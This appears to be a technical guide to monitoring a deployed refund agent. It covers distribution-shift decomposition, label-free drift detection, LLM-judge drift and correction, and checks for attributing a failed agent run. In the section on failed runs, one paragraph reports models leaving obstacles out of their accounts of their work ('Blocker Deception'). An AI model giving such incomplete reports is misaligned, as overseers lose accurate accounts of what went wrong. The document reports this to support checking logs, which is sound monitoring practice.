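When cases have many fields, nobody can count how often each kind occurs, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. Given equal numbers of both, they weight each old case by the estimated probability that it is new, and each new case by the probability that it is old. An old cross-border order would get a weight of 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 and an old routine order 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.38. Cases that the classifier confidently places in their own period get little weight. The method needs right answers from both periods, but measuring performance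 takes far fewer of them than training a new model.

Losses in the three steps suggest different repairs, and the researchers tried several on census data. Their West Virginia employment model lost accuracy in Maryland partly because they had deliberately left out education, which affects whether people have a job and tends to be higher in Maryland. The decomposition attributed much of the loss to the performance step, because people who looked alike in the remaining fields had different chances of employment in the two states. This is the same problem as the missing price groups at the shop. When the researchers added education and retrained on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

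In two other experiments, the training data had the wrong mix of ages. One model learned only from people aged 25 or under, whose employment is easier to predict, and was right 66% of the time on the general population. Most of its loss of accuracy appeared in the step from the shared mix to the new one, which suggested collecting data on older people. Doing so raised accuracy to 73%. The other model's data included older people but had too many young ones. More of its loss appeared in the step from the old mix to the shared one, which suggested that reweighting the existing data would be enough. Reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

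The method can also explain why a repair failed. DANN trains a model so that its internal features look alike in old and new data. On satellite images, it reduced the loss from changes in the mix of features, as intended. But the loss from the same features having different correct answers in the two periods grew so much that the model did no better on new images than one with ordinary training.

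### Dividing the rise among several causes

"Performance" and "mix" are broad categories. A shop may want to know whether the trouble lies in order destinations, delivery times or prices, and changes in these fields often cause one another. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, handle this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph splits the data distribution into one factor per variable. At the shop, part of it might be

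p(destination) × p(delivery time | destination)

If more parcels go abroad, delivery times get longer overall, and testing each field separately would flag both destination and delivery time. But if parcels sent abroad take as long as they did before, the relationship between destination and delivery time has not changed, so none of the rise in errors should be attributed to it.

The method then switches the factors from their old form to their new one in every possible order. Each factor's share, called its Shapley value, is the average change in error at the moment it switches:

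share of d = average over all orders of [error just after switching d − error just before]

For the refund agent, with only two factors, the mix's share is (3 + 4.2) / 2 = 3.6 points and performance's share is (2 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.4 points. The shares always add up to the total rise, and a factor that reduced errors has a negative share. Because of the averaging, the shares don't depend on the order of the factors, but the choice to average is itself a convention.

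No real data exist for most combinations in which only some factors have changed, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the error in each by reweighting old cases. Ten factors give 1,024 combinations, and longer lists of factors require approximations.

The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The model was trained on data from Midwestern hospitals, with many older patients removed so that one cause of failure would be known in advance. They then applied the model to only 250 patients from hospitals in the South. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. Retraining with more older Midwestern patients improved the score in the South by 10.8%, more than retraining on both regions or on the few Southern patients alone.

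The method's result depends on having the right graph. In a simulation where only the relation between input and answer had changed, the method attributed none of the loss to the inputs when given the correct graph. With the arrow reversed, it divided the loss between the frequency of each answer and the inputs that go with each answer. Data alone generally can't show which way an arrow points, so someone has to know how the records are produced.

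A list of separate variables without arrows can be worse, because it can miss a change in how the variables are related. In a test with colored images of digits, a model had learned to rely on color, and the researchers changed the relation between color and label. With the correct graph, the analysis attributed the whole performance loss to that change. With the list, it attributed nothing to color, because each color was as common as before. A wrong graph doesn't always ruin the analysis, though. In another test, a graph that connected every variable to every other gave noisy results but mostly identified the main cause.

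Small samples also make the estimates unreliable. In a simulation with a single input, the true share due to the changed relation was about 0.17. The typical error of the paper's preferred estimator was about that large with 1,000 cases and fell to roughly 0.04 with 50,000. A shop with a few hundred graded refunds should treat a detailed breakdown as a list of possible causes to check.

Feng and colleagues' method doesn't require the full graph. The user only has to separate baseline fields, such as a patient's age, from later ones, such as diagnoses. The method gives confidence intervals for its results, but it measures the share of variation in performance changes that a field can explain, which is harder to translate into points of error. Feng and colleagues also warn that the same statistical result can call for different repairs. If a diagnosis has become more common because hospitals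 admit different patients, retraining may help. If staff have started to record it differently, changing how they record it may be better.

### Finding the groups that suffered most

An average can conceal a serious decline in one group, and the cause may differ from group to group. SHIFT, the method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, searches for such groups. The user first chooses the smallest group worth worrying about, such as 5% of cases, and the largest acceptable decline. SHIFT then works in two stages:

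1. It tests whether any group of that size has suffered a larger decline because of a new mix of inputs, and separately whether any has because of a new relation between inputs and answers. One part of the data suggests the group, and another part tests it, so the search doesn't count its own lucky finds as evidence.
2. If it finds a group, it tests whether a change in one field, or a few, could account for the decline.

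In its second stage, SHIFT keeps a field as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so a small sample may leave many fields on the list.

In one trial, a model that predicts who has public health insurance was applied first to data from Nebraska and then to data from Louisiana. Its accuracy fell by 13.7% overall and by 19.4% in a group that made up half of the Louisiana data. SHIFT identified demographic fields as a possible explanation. Updating the model only for that group, using those fields, raised its overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.748. Retraining it for everyone on all fields raised the AUC to 0.730. The uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap, but retraining for everyone also made predictions worse for some people.

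The other trial exposed a data fault. A model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital lost 6.1% of its accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to one that serves many disadvantaged patients. SHIFT's leading explanation for both kinds of change was the same field, the number of emergency visits. The researchers suspected that the field meant something different at each hospital, and found that the hospitals extracted it differently. After they corrected this, the test for a harmful change in the mix of inputs no longer found one. If the same field appears on both of SHIFT's lists, an operator should check its definition before retraining the model.

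### Why the model check has to come first

All of these methods assume that the model, f, is the same in both periods. A harness update that makes the refund agent worse at converting currencies could raise its cross-border error rate from 12% to 16% without any change in the world. The simple calculation would still attribute 3 points to the mix and 2 to performance. An analyst who assumed the model was unchanged would mistake those 2 points for concept drift and look for a new customs rule.

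A model-side fault can also be counted in the mix part. The last step in Cai and colleagues' decomposition uses the new error rates, so it would include 0.73 of the 2 points that the currency fault caused. If the update instead truncated the long records of bundles, and the shop had never sold bundles before, that step would include the entire fault, as if the agent had always been bad at bundles.

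So the shop should first run the current agent on its fixed test inputs and then, if possible, run the archived agent on the new cross-border cases. If the archived agent errs on 12% of them, the current agent has become worse. If it also errs on 16%, the rise comes from the cases, the data or the rules. The same grader should again mark both periods.

The shop can still use decomposition if the model has changed. It can run the current agent on the old cases too, as in the two-by-two comparison, and split the difference between that agent's results on old and new cases. This holds the model fixed, and the shop can report the effect of the model change separately.

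### Estimating the error rate before the answers arrive

The decompositions also need right answers for new cases. Until those arrive, an operator can only estimate.

Once the shop sees that half its orders are cross-border, it can apply the old error rates to the new mix and predict a 7% error rate. This mix calculation is importance weighting with two groups. It leaves out the 2 points from worse performance, because the shop can't detect them from the orders.

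When the data faults are known, an operator can improve on this by introducing the same faults into old cases and then reweighting them. Leest and colleagues tested this method on their streaming data with missing values. Its estimates of accuracy were off by 3 points on average, compared with 5 for ordinary reweighting and 13 for assuming that accuracy had not changed. They assumed that engineers had correctly identified every fault.

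Another approach uses the model's own confidence. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, or ATC:

1. On old cases with known answers, find the confidence level t below which the share of cases equals the error rate.
2. On new cases, count the share with confidence below t. That share is the estimated error rate.

Suppose the refund agent had a 4% error rate and gave 4% of old cases a confidence below 0.7. If 7% of new cases fall below 0.7, ATC estimates an error rate of 7%. The method requires the share of low-confidence cases to keep matching the share of errors, but the low-confidence cases don't have to be the wrong ones. On a range of image and language datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. A shop would first need a meaningful confidence score from its agent, and the threshold would be valid only for the agent version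 on which it was set. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) lists reliability on an unseen model as a separate difficulty for such estimators.

### Detecting harmful shifts without labels

An operator may not need an exact error rate, only an alarm when errors increase. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) gives a continuous test that limits false alarms and allows any kind of shift, but it needs at least some right answers, immediately or after a delay. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace those answers with the predictions of a second model:

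1. Train the second model on old cases to predict how large the main model's error will be.
2. Choose a threshold above which most of the flagged old cases really did have large errors.
3. Track the share of new cases above the threshold, and raise an alarm when it exceeds the old level by more than chance and a chosen tolerance allow.

The second model can be crude. For the refund agent, it might learn little more than that cross-border orders often go wrong, but its predicted errors would still rise if the share of those orders rose from 20% to 50%. In the experiments, these models typically explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. Across thousands of artificial shifts, the method still detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false.

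The method performed worse on real changes. The researchers trained income models on 2014 census data from each US state and Puerto Rico, then applied them to other places and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The absence of an alarm from such a monitor is therefore poor evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

A rival method, Detectron, trains a second classifier to agree with the main model on old data and disagree with it on new data. In a comparison on health data, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. At the largest sample size, Amoukou and colleagues' method detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false.

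The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that cases with high predicted error but low actual error do not become more common. A new product that looks difficult but is handled well by the agent would violate this assumption. It held in only about half of the researchers' tests, although the violations were very small, often below one percentage point.

### Why these estimates fail under concept drift

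In the earlier example, the shop cuts its return period to 30 days but the agent keeps reading the old policy. The agent pays late refunds as confidently as before, so ATC still estimates an error rate of 4% when the true rate is 9%. The second model in Amoukou and colleagues' method learned from cases when these refunds were correct, so it predicts small errors and raises no alarm.

The proof by Garg and colleagues implies that every such estimate relies on assumptions, stated or not, about what has stayed the same. Newer methods relax these assumptions but still need some. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the labels and a few inputs to change together. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports a detection power of 0.848 for shifts in a few inputs, compared with about 0.14 for other methods, in a test with linear models.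 Neither method would help the shop with an unannounced change of policy.

A small audit can supply the missing information, even if it doesn't produce enough data to train a new agent. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a limited number of new labels to estimate where the existing model is still correct. In one example, the inputs stay the same but a constant share of labels becomes random, so the audit has to estimate only one number, the model's new accuracy.

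The shop can compare its label-free estimate with an audit. Applying the old error rates to the new mix gives an estimate of 7%, while the error rate in the audit is 9%. If the agent and the grader haven't changed and the audit is large enough to rule out chance, the 2-point gap is the part of the rise that the recorded mix can't explain. Staff can then read the cross-border errors to find out whether a rule has changed, a field is wrong or the shop's groups are too broad.

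## Detecting change in text, images and other unstructured data

Unlike an order record, a customer's message has no fields to test. The shop could track the number of words in each message, but this would miss a change in what customers ask for if the messages stayed the same length. Treating each word as a field doesn't work well either, because "I want my money back" and "please refund me" mean the same thing but share no words.

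Each pixel in a photo is a number and could be treated as a field, but there are far too many to test separately. Seldon gives the example of a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels, which has 40,000 dimensions. With a Bonferroni correction, a pixel would count as changed only if its p-value were below 0.00000125. A single pixel also reveals little about the picture. If a customer holds the camera slightly further to the left, thousands of pixels change even though the damage to the parcel is the same.

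The usual approach is to replace each item with something easier to compare, such as an embedding, a classifier's estimate of its age, or a few facts extracted from it.

### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model turns each message or photo into a list of several hundred numbers, and items with similar content get similar lists. The shop can then test for a change as follows:

1. Draw random samples of messages from the reference period and from now.
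2. Embed all of them with the same version of the same model.
3. If necessary, compress the embeddings to fewer dimensions. Any compressor that needs training should learn from old messages outside the reference sample. Otherwise it may fit that sample too closely and make the test oversensitive.
4. Compare the two sets with MMD and a permutation test, or test each dimension separately and correct for the number of tests.

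Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many versions of this procedure, and Seldon's library still follows their design. They altered handwritten digits and small photographs in many ways, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing most of one class. They then recorded how often each method detected the change:

| New images | Raw pixels | Outputs of the deployed classifier | Classifier trained to tell old from new |
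|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 36% | 47% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 79% | 67% |

The best method overall used the probabilities that the deployed classifier already assigned to each class, so it didn't need a special embedding model. The figures are averages over obvious and barely visible changes, so results for one particular change could be much better or worse. Detection also depends on how many items change. With 1,000 new images, the best method detected 84% of the changes that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected a tenth of them.

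Rabanser and colleagues tested only images and left text for later work. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) used messages people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. It compared 1,000 earlier messages with 1,000 later ones using MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is close to 1 for similar collections and close to 0 for very different ones. Random samples from the whole period scored 0.96 on average, while samples from different months scored 0.54. A thousand messages from each period can therefore be enough to reveal changes in people's requests over a few months.

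However, the size of a shift is a poor predictor of how much it harms performance. Seegmiller and Preum trained small models on one set of prompts and compared them with models trained on prompts like those in the test. Models trained on earlier months lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on a different group of users lost 87% and won 2%, although the average shift between user groups was slightly smaller (0.61). The experiment's design may explain part of this gap, because both models in the comparison over time could be trained on some of the same months.

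*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested an unchanged tumor-detection model on tissue images from only two new hospitals, which used different scanners. MMD was about 25 times its normal level at both hospitals, but the model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose slightly at the other. The model's confidence moved in the same direction as its AUC at each hospital, so confidence distinguished the harmful shift from the harmless one. But confidence still can't reveal concept drift, such as an unannounced change in the return policy.

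The same approach works for other kinds of data. *Sustaining model performance for covid-19 detection from dynamic audio data* (2024) describes a monitor that embeds audio recordings, computes MMD for each new batch and uses CUSUM to decide when to raise an alarm.

A shop often has a large archive and only a few new messages. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) presents a test for samples of very different sizes. It counts how many old items have another old item as their nearest neighbor. With 1,000 old messages and 100 new ones, an old message's nearest neighbor should be old about 91% of the time (999/1,099) if nothing has changed. If the new messages form a group of their own, the share rises toward 100%. The test was competitive with established methods at detecting artificial text and hallucinations, but its value for monitoring customer messages is less certain.

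Every embedding test also depends on what the embedding model learned to treat as similar. A model that groups messages by topic might give almost the same embedding to "I bought this 25 days ago" and "I bought this 45 days ago", although the difference determines whether the shop owes a refund.

### Training a classifier to tell old from new

The shop can also train a classifier on half of the old and new messages and test it on the other half, as it might with order records. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that a classifier based on word counts can detect only changes in word frequency. The paper instead trains a two-layer language model, which can also detect changes in grammar, content and style but is small enough to limit overfitting.

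This method needs a lot of data. Suppose a tenth of the new messages ask the shop to refund customs charges, which no customer did before, and the rest have not changed. Even the best possible classifier can recognize only that tenth and has to guess on the others, so its accuracy can't exceed 55%. The shop would need about 620 unseen messages to reliably tell 55% from 50%, and more for training. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that the classifier needs more training examples when the two distributions are more alike. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) modifies the test to make better use of a weak classifier. The modified test detected more changes than the standard version on blurred, distorted and noisy photographs.

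The classifier's main advantage is that it can rank items by how confidently it classifies them as new. Rabanser and colleagues found an unexpected shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Many of the highest-ranked images were sixes, which lean slightly further to the right in the training set, a real difference that did no harm.

People can also label the highest-ranked items with the correct answers and check how the deployed model handled them. In the image experiments, this separated harmful shifts from harmless ones with very few labels. It won't give the refund agent's overall error rate, because the items that look newest are not typical of the rest.

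The shop should read some of these messages before drawing any conclusions. A classifier might be right 99% of the time just because a new version of the web form adds a line to the end of every message.

### Describing the difference in words

A language model can do much of this reading. But if the shop simply shows it two sets of messages and asks for differences, it will usually find some, including differences that arose by chance. Several recent methods therefore check each proposed difference on other items:

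1. Show the model a sample of old and new messages and ask how they differ.
2. Turn each answer into a question about a single message, such as "Does the customer mention customs charges?"
3. Have a person or a model answer the question for held-out messages without knowing which period they come from.
4. Test whether the answers differ between the periods, and correct for the number of questions.

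*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to the outputs of two models. A checker scores each held-out text from 0 to 100, and the method controls the false discovery rate across all the proposed differences. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) applies a similar method to driving scenes. Its proposer works from small subsets because current models can't compare large image collections directly. A separate ranker then scores the proposals on the full collections. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025), a person does the checking.

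The check has to be strict enough for the sample size. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) accepts a difference if the share of documents with the property differs by more than 1%. That threshold would be too lenient for the shop. If 10% of messages mention a late delivery and the shop checks 500 from each period, chance alone can easily produce a gap of three percentage points.

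A random sample can easily miss a rare change. If 2% of new messages concern a new scam, a sample of 50 will contain none of them 36% of the time. The shop can improve its chances by showing the model the messages the classifier ranked as newest. A confirmed difference may also be only a small part of what changed, so *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* includes a measure of how complete a description is. A value near zero means the description leaves out most of the systematic difference.

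### Extracting fields from text

Once the shop knows what to look for, it can turn the messages into structured data. A language model reads each one and fills in fixed fields, such as the reason for the return and whether the customer mentions customs charges. The shop then tests these fields just as it tests the fields in the order record.

This takes far fewer messages than a classifier. If none of 100 old messages mention customs charges and 10 of 100 new ones do, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0015. Even a perfect classifier needed about 620 test messages to detect the same change. The shop should choose the fields before it looks at the messages it will test, or test them on a fresh sample. Otherwise, it may mistake a chance difference in the first sample for a real change.

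Image files often come with metadata that can help detect change. Guan and Zhou describe CheXstray, a monitor for chest X-rays that tests this metadata as well as features of the image and the model's outputs.

Tests on extracted fields can't detect a change in a property that nobody thought to extract. Seegmiller and Preum consider this a serious limitation for deployed language models, because future prompts may differ in ways that no one expects. When they read 30 pairs of earlier and later prompts, they noticed that the later ones tended to be longer and contain more formatting instructions. A monitor that recorded only each prompt's topic would have missed both differences.

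### When the embedding model changes

A new embedding model produces different numbers for the same message. If the shop compares embeddings from the old model with embeddings from the new one, it will find a large shift even if customers write as before. Panellists in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) discussed embedding drift as a possible source of significant errors in agent systems.

The shop can check for this by embedding a few stored messages again and comparing the new embeddings with the saved ones. If they differ by more than the usual rounding noise, the shop should embed the whole reference sample again with the current model, which is possible only if it kept the original messages.

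Re-embedding a large archive takes a lot of computation, and changing the embedding model can disrupt other systems too. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that moving every dependent model to a new version can take months. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) instead trains a small layer that converts new embeddings into the old format. It recovered 95–99% of the search performance of a full update with less than a hundredth of the computation. That may be good enough for search, but it's risky for detecting drift, because any remaining mismatch affects only the new messages and will show up as a change in a large sample.

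Changing the embedding model can also cause real errors. If the refund agent finds policy text by comparing embeddings, and the shop updates the model for queries but not for the stored policies, the agent may retrieve the wrong passages. The drift monitor would raise an alarm the same week refund errors increased, so the shop could easily conclude that its customers had changed.

### When the judge changes

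The shop might use an LLM judge to grade far more cases than its staff could. The judge's sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right decisions that it accepts. If e is the agent's true error rate, then

flagged share = sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In the reference period, it flags 0.90 × 4% + 0.05 × 96% = 8.4% of cases, more than twice the true error rate. Two very different events can then produce almost the same alarm:

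| | True error rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 4% | 90% | 95% | 8.4% |
| The agent gets worse | 9% | 90% | 95% | 12.7% |
| The judge gets stricter | 4% | 90% | 90% | 13.2% |

More cases won't help, because either event could plausibly produce 12.7% or 13.2%. The shop has to rerun the judge on a fixed set of cases that people have already marked. Out of 400 correct decisions, the original judge would wrongly flag about 20 and the stricter one about 40. To detect this change reliably, the set needs about 160 correct decisions if the stricter judge repeats all the old false alarms and adds new ones, or about 430 if its false alarms are unrelated to the old ones.

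If the fixed set of human-marked cases is too small, Li's method can miss a change in the judge or wrongly attribute it to the agent. With 50 cases instead of 200, re-marked a quarter as often, the method detected a real new judge version in only 7% of runs instead of all of them. In a simulation with a harsher judge, the smaller setup attributed the change to the agent in 48 of 60 runs, because the judge's lower scores set off the main alarm long before the fixed cases revealed the cause. When a stricter scoring prompt caused the same problem in the larger setup, waiting for 300 more cases instead of 50 before attributing the change to the agent reduced wrong verdicts from 29 to 10 out of 120.

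Zhang and Yang also found shifts in both directions among judges they used through an API. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on their fixed research proposals and by 0.73 on a wider pool, while a larger DeepSeek model was more lenient than a smaller one. The new Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so adding or subtracting a constant could not restore the old scores. Zhang and Yang recommend recalibrating if all the scores have moved together, regrading the old items if their order has changed, and rejecting the new judge if it no longer distinguishes good items from bad ones. The results for one task may not apply to another. The new Mistral gave nearly all the proposals the same score but still distinguished good code reviews from bad ones.

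### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the shop knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the equation above for the true error rate:

e = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. When the agent gets worse, the estimate is (0.1265 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 9%. When the judge gets stricter, the estimate is (0.132 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 4%. But if the shop doesn't notice that the judge got stricter and keeps using 95% for the specificity, the estimate is 9.6%, which looks like a precise measurement of a worse agent even though the judge is what changed.

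*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers. People had labeled 164 pairs as similar or not. GPT-5.4, the judge, correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and 91 of the 94 others (a specificity of 96.8%). None of the labeled pairs had two human-written comments, so the researchers had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for such pairs, an assumption they call plausible but untested.

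The formula can also give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalog depended on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. If a judge flags right and wrong decisions equally often, its flags provide no information for the correction to use.

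A judge with low sensitivity is especially dangerous because its reports look reassuring. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge in production agents that, much like the refund agent, handle transactions over several turns. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one batch, it flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula gives zero or less for such a batch, whatever the sensitivity, so only human marks can show how many errors there are.

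An unchanged judge can also mislead the shop when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of correct decisions on routine orders and 18% on cross-border ones. If cross-border orders grow from 20% to 50% of the total, the judge's overall specificity falls from about 95% to just over 90%. Re-testing the judge on the old fixed set would show no change, so the shop would wrongly blame the agent for all the extra flags. The shop should instead measure the judge separately on each type of order and add new types to the test set. The people who label these cases shouldn't see the judge's verdict first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a labeling form that displayed the verdict, and acknowledges that this may have biased the human labels toward the judge's.

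### How many human marks the correction needs

The corrected rate is uncertain because the shop has to estimate the judge's specificity and sensitivity too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for this. Let F be the flagged share among n judged cases, and suppose people have marked r right and w wrong decisions to test the judge. With e as the corrected error rate, its variance is approximately

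[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − e)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/r + e² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/w] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

When errors are rare, the term with r dominates. Suppose the shop has 10,000 judged cases, plus 200 decisions that people marked right and 100 they marked wrong. Its estimate for the reference period is 4% plus or minus 3.5 points, a range too wide to be much use. Narrowing it to plus or minus one point would take about 2,300 decisions marked right, even with unlimited judge calls. People could reach the same precision without a judge by marking about 1,500 random cases.

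The judge is much better at measuring a change. If its specificity is really 94% instead of 95%, both periods' estimates are too high by nearly the same amount, and the error mostly cancels when the shop subtracts one from the other. With the same marked set and 10,000 judged cases in each period, the shop could measure the five-point rise, from 4% to 9%, to within about one point. This only works if the judge's error rates are the same in both periods.

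If the shop can't be sure of that, it can audit random cases from each period and use the judge only to refine the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes one such method, PPI++:

error rate = human error rate in the audit + λ × (flagged share of all cases − flagged share in the audit)

Suppose people find errors in 8% of the audited new cases. The judge flags 11% of those cases but 12.7% of all new cases, so the audit probably contains slightly too few errors. Setting λ to minimize the variance gives about 0.63 here, and the estimate becomes 8% + 0.63 × 1.7% ≈ 9.1%. With this judge and many judged cases, the method reduces the human marking needed by about a third when the error rate is 4% and by about half when it is 9%. The shop doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity, but it has to use one version of the judge throughout the period and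 audit a random sample of that period's cases. Lee and colleagues show that existing alternatives to the Rogan–Gladen formula can be biased when the audited cases differ systematically from the rest.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) extends the idea to continuous monitoring. In one experiment, a small language model began to receive harder questions partway through. Adding another model's labels to a limited number of human labels considerably shortened the time to an alarm, and more accurate labeling models gave tighter estimates.

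### Choosing a method

The sample sizes below are rough guides based on the refund example and the studies above. Detecting an obvious change takes fewer cases, and detecting a subtle one may take thousands.

| Situation | Where to start | Cases needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured fields | Check for data faults, then test each field | A few hundred per period | Changes in how fields combine |
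| Free text | Test embeddings, then describe the difference in words and check it on held-out messages | About 1,000 per period | Rare topics and small but important details |
| Images | Test the file metadata, then embeddings or the model's own outputs | Hundreds to thousands per period | Whether the change does any harm |
| Mixed traces | Extract fields such as tools called, number of steps and error codes, and embed the messages separately | A few hundred runs per period | Changes in the order of events, unless a field records it |
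| Few cases | Choose a few fields in advance, extract them and read every case | About 100 per period for a new topic in a tenth of messages | Anything outside the chosen fields |
| Few human labels | Combine a random audit with an LLM judge | About half to two-thirds as many human marks as an audit without a judge | Rare errors that the audit happens not to include |
| No labels | Use embeddings and the agent's confidence to decide when to start an audit | About 380 audited cases per period to tell 4% from 9% | Concept drift, until people mark some new cases |

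## Deciding whether a failed agent run was the agent's fault

The methods described so far compare hundreds of cases at a time. The shop might learn from them that its agent now makes more mistakes on cross-border orders, but to find out why, someone usually has to read individual failed runs. Suppose a customer in Canada asks for a refund on a coat that arrived 20 days ago. The return period is 30 days, so the shop owes the refund, but the agent refuses it, saying the return period has ended. That decision was wrong, but the agent may not have had the information it needed to get it right.

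The failure may also have been bad luck. Huo and colleagues note that bad luck can be hard to distinguish from a real defect or a condition in the environment.

### Five checks, from the tools inward

The shop can start with the tools and work toward the model's reasoning. The first two checks need only the stored logs.

1. Did every tool respond? If the carrier's tracking service timed out, the agent may have counted the 30 days from the dispatch date instead.
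2. Did each response match its documented format? Suppose the documentation promises dates such as 2026-11-04, but the service has begun to send 04/11/2026. The agent could then take 4 November for 11 April.
3. Was the task still possible? If the shop has moved the order to an archive that the refund tool can't reach, no sequence of actions will pay the refund. The best the agent can do is pass the case to staff.
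4. Did the information reach the model? The tracking service may send its events in pages, with the delivery on page two, or the harness may cut off a long response. To tell these apart, the shop compares what the tool sent with the text that entered the model's input.
5. Did the agent act sensibly on what it had? If the model had the delivery date and the 30-day rule in front of it and still refused, the mistake was its own.

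A problem at one check doesn't rule out another at a later check. The agent can't prevent a timeout, but it should try again or ask staff before it guesses a delivery date. If it guesses without doing either, the shop needs to fix both the timeout and the agent's response to it.

The answers should come from the tool logs, because an agent's account of a run may leave out what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. If the refund agent's closing note gives the expired return period as the reason and omits the timeout, anyone who reads only the note will blame the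 agent's arithmetic.

### An independent attempt at the same task

The third check is often the hardest, since a trace shows what the agent tried but not whether something else would have worked. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, borrow a software engineering technique in which testers run the same input through two independent systems and compare the results. Their tool, AIProbe, gives the agent's task to a separate planner that can take the same actions. The failure is the agent's fault if the planner succeeds, and the environment's if no solution exists. For example, a warehouse robot may fail to deliver its packages because it plans its routes badly or because a new pallet has blocked every route.

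AIProbe first generates 10,000 varied tasks in a simulator. The planner then searches each one for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal safely, and the agent attempts the tasks that the planner could solve. Mehta and colleagues tried this in five domains. They used a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, three agents that must each reach a landmark without bumping into one another, a two-legged walking robot, the game Flappy Bird and a grid with lava tiles. The figures below are for the standard agent in each domain, averaged over ten sets of tasks:

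| Domain | Solvable | Impossible | Undecided | Agent failures on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 9,975 | 25 | 0 | 263 |
| Three agents | 9,939 | 48 | 13 | 98 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 7,692 | 268 |
| Lava grid | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 0 |

On the lava grid, the agent failed 68% of the tasks and was never at fault. When the researchers removed lava from the agent's picture of the world, it also failed about 2,138 of the solvable tasks. But the number of failures doesn't always show how defective an agent is. In the aircraft domain, the version with the most defects failed only 96 solvable tasks, because it flew faster and so avoided collisions.

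The walking robot is missing from the table. It failed about 7,880 of its 10,000 tasks, and AIProbe could not attribute any of these failures. The planner assumes that the same actions always produce the same result, but the robot's physics simulator is slightly random. Customers and live websites are much less predictable than the simulator.

The planner can also fail. Finding a solution proves that a task is possible, but failing to find one doesn't prove the task impossible unless the search covered every option. With a limit of 30 minutes per task, the planner ran out of time on 7,711 of 10,000 Flappy Bird tasks. Results also depend on which planner is used. In the aircraft domain, a simple exhaustive search found 3 tasks impossible and ran out of time on 22, while AIProbe's faster search classed 22 as impossible and ran out of time on 1.

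Judging the agent by the planner's success can also be unfair. The planner can try a route in the simulator, find that it ends in lava and go back, but the agent gets one attempt and knows only what it observes. The planner's solution therefore shows that the task was possible, but the fourth check is still needed to establish whether the agent had the information to do it.

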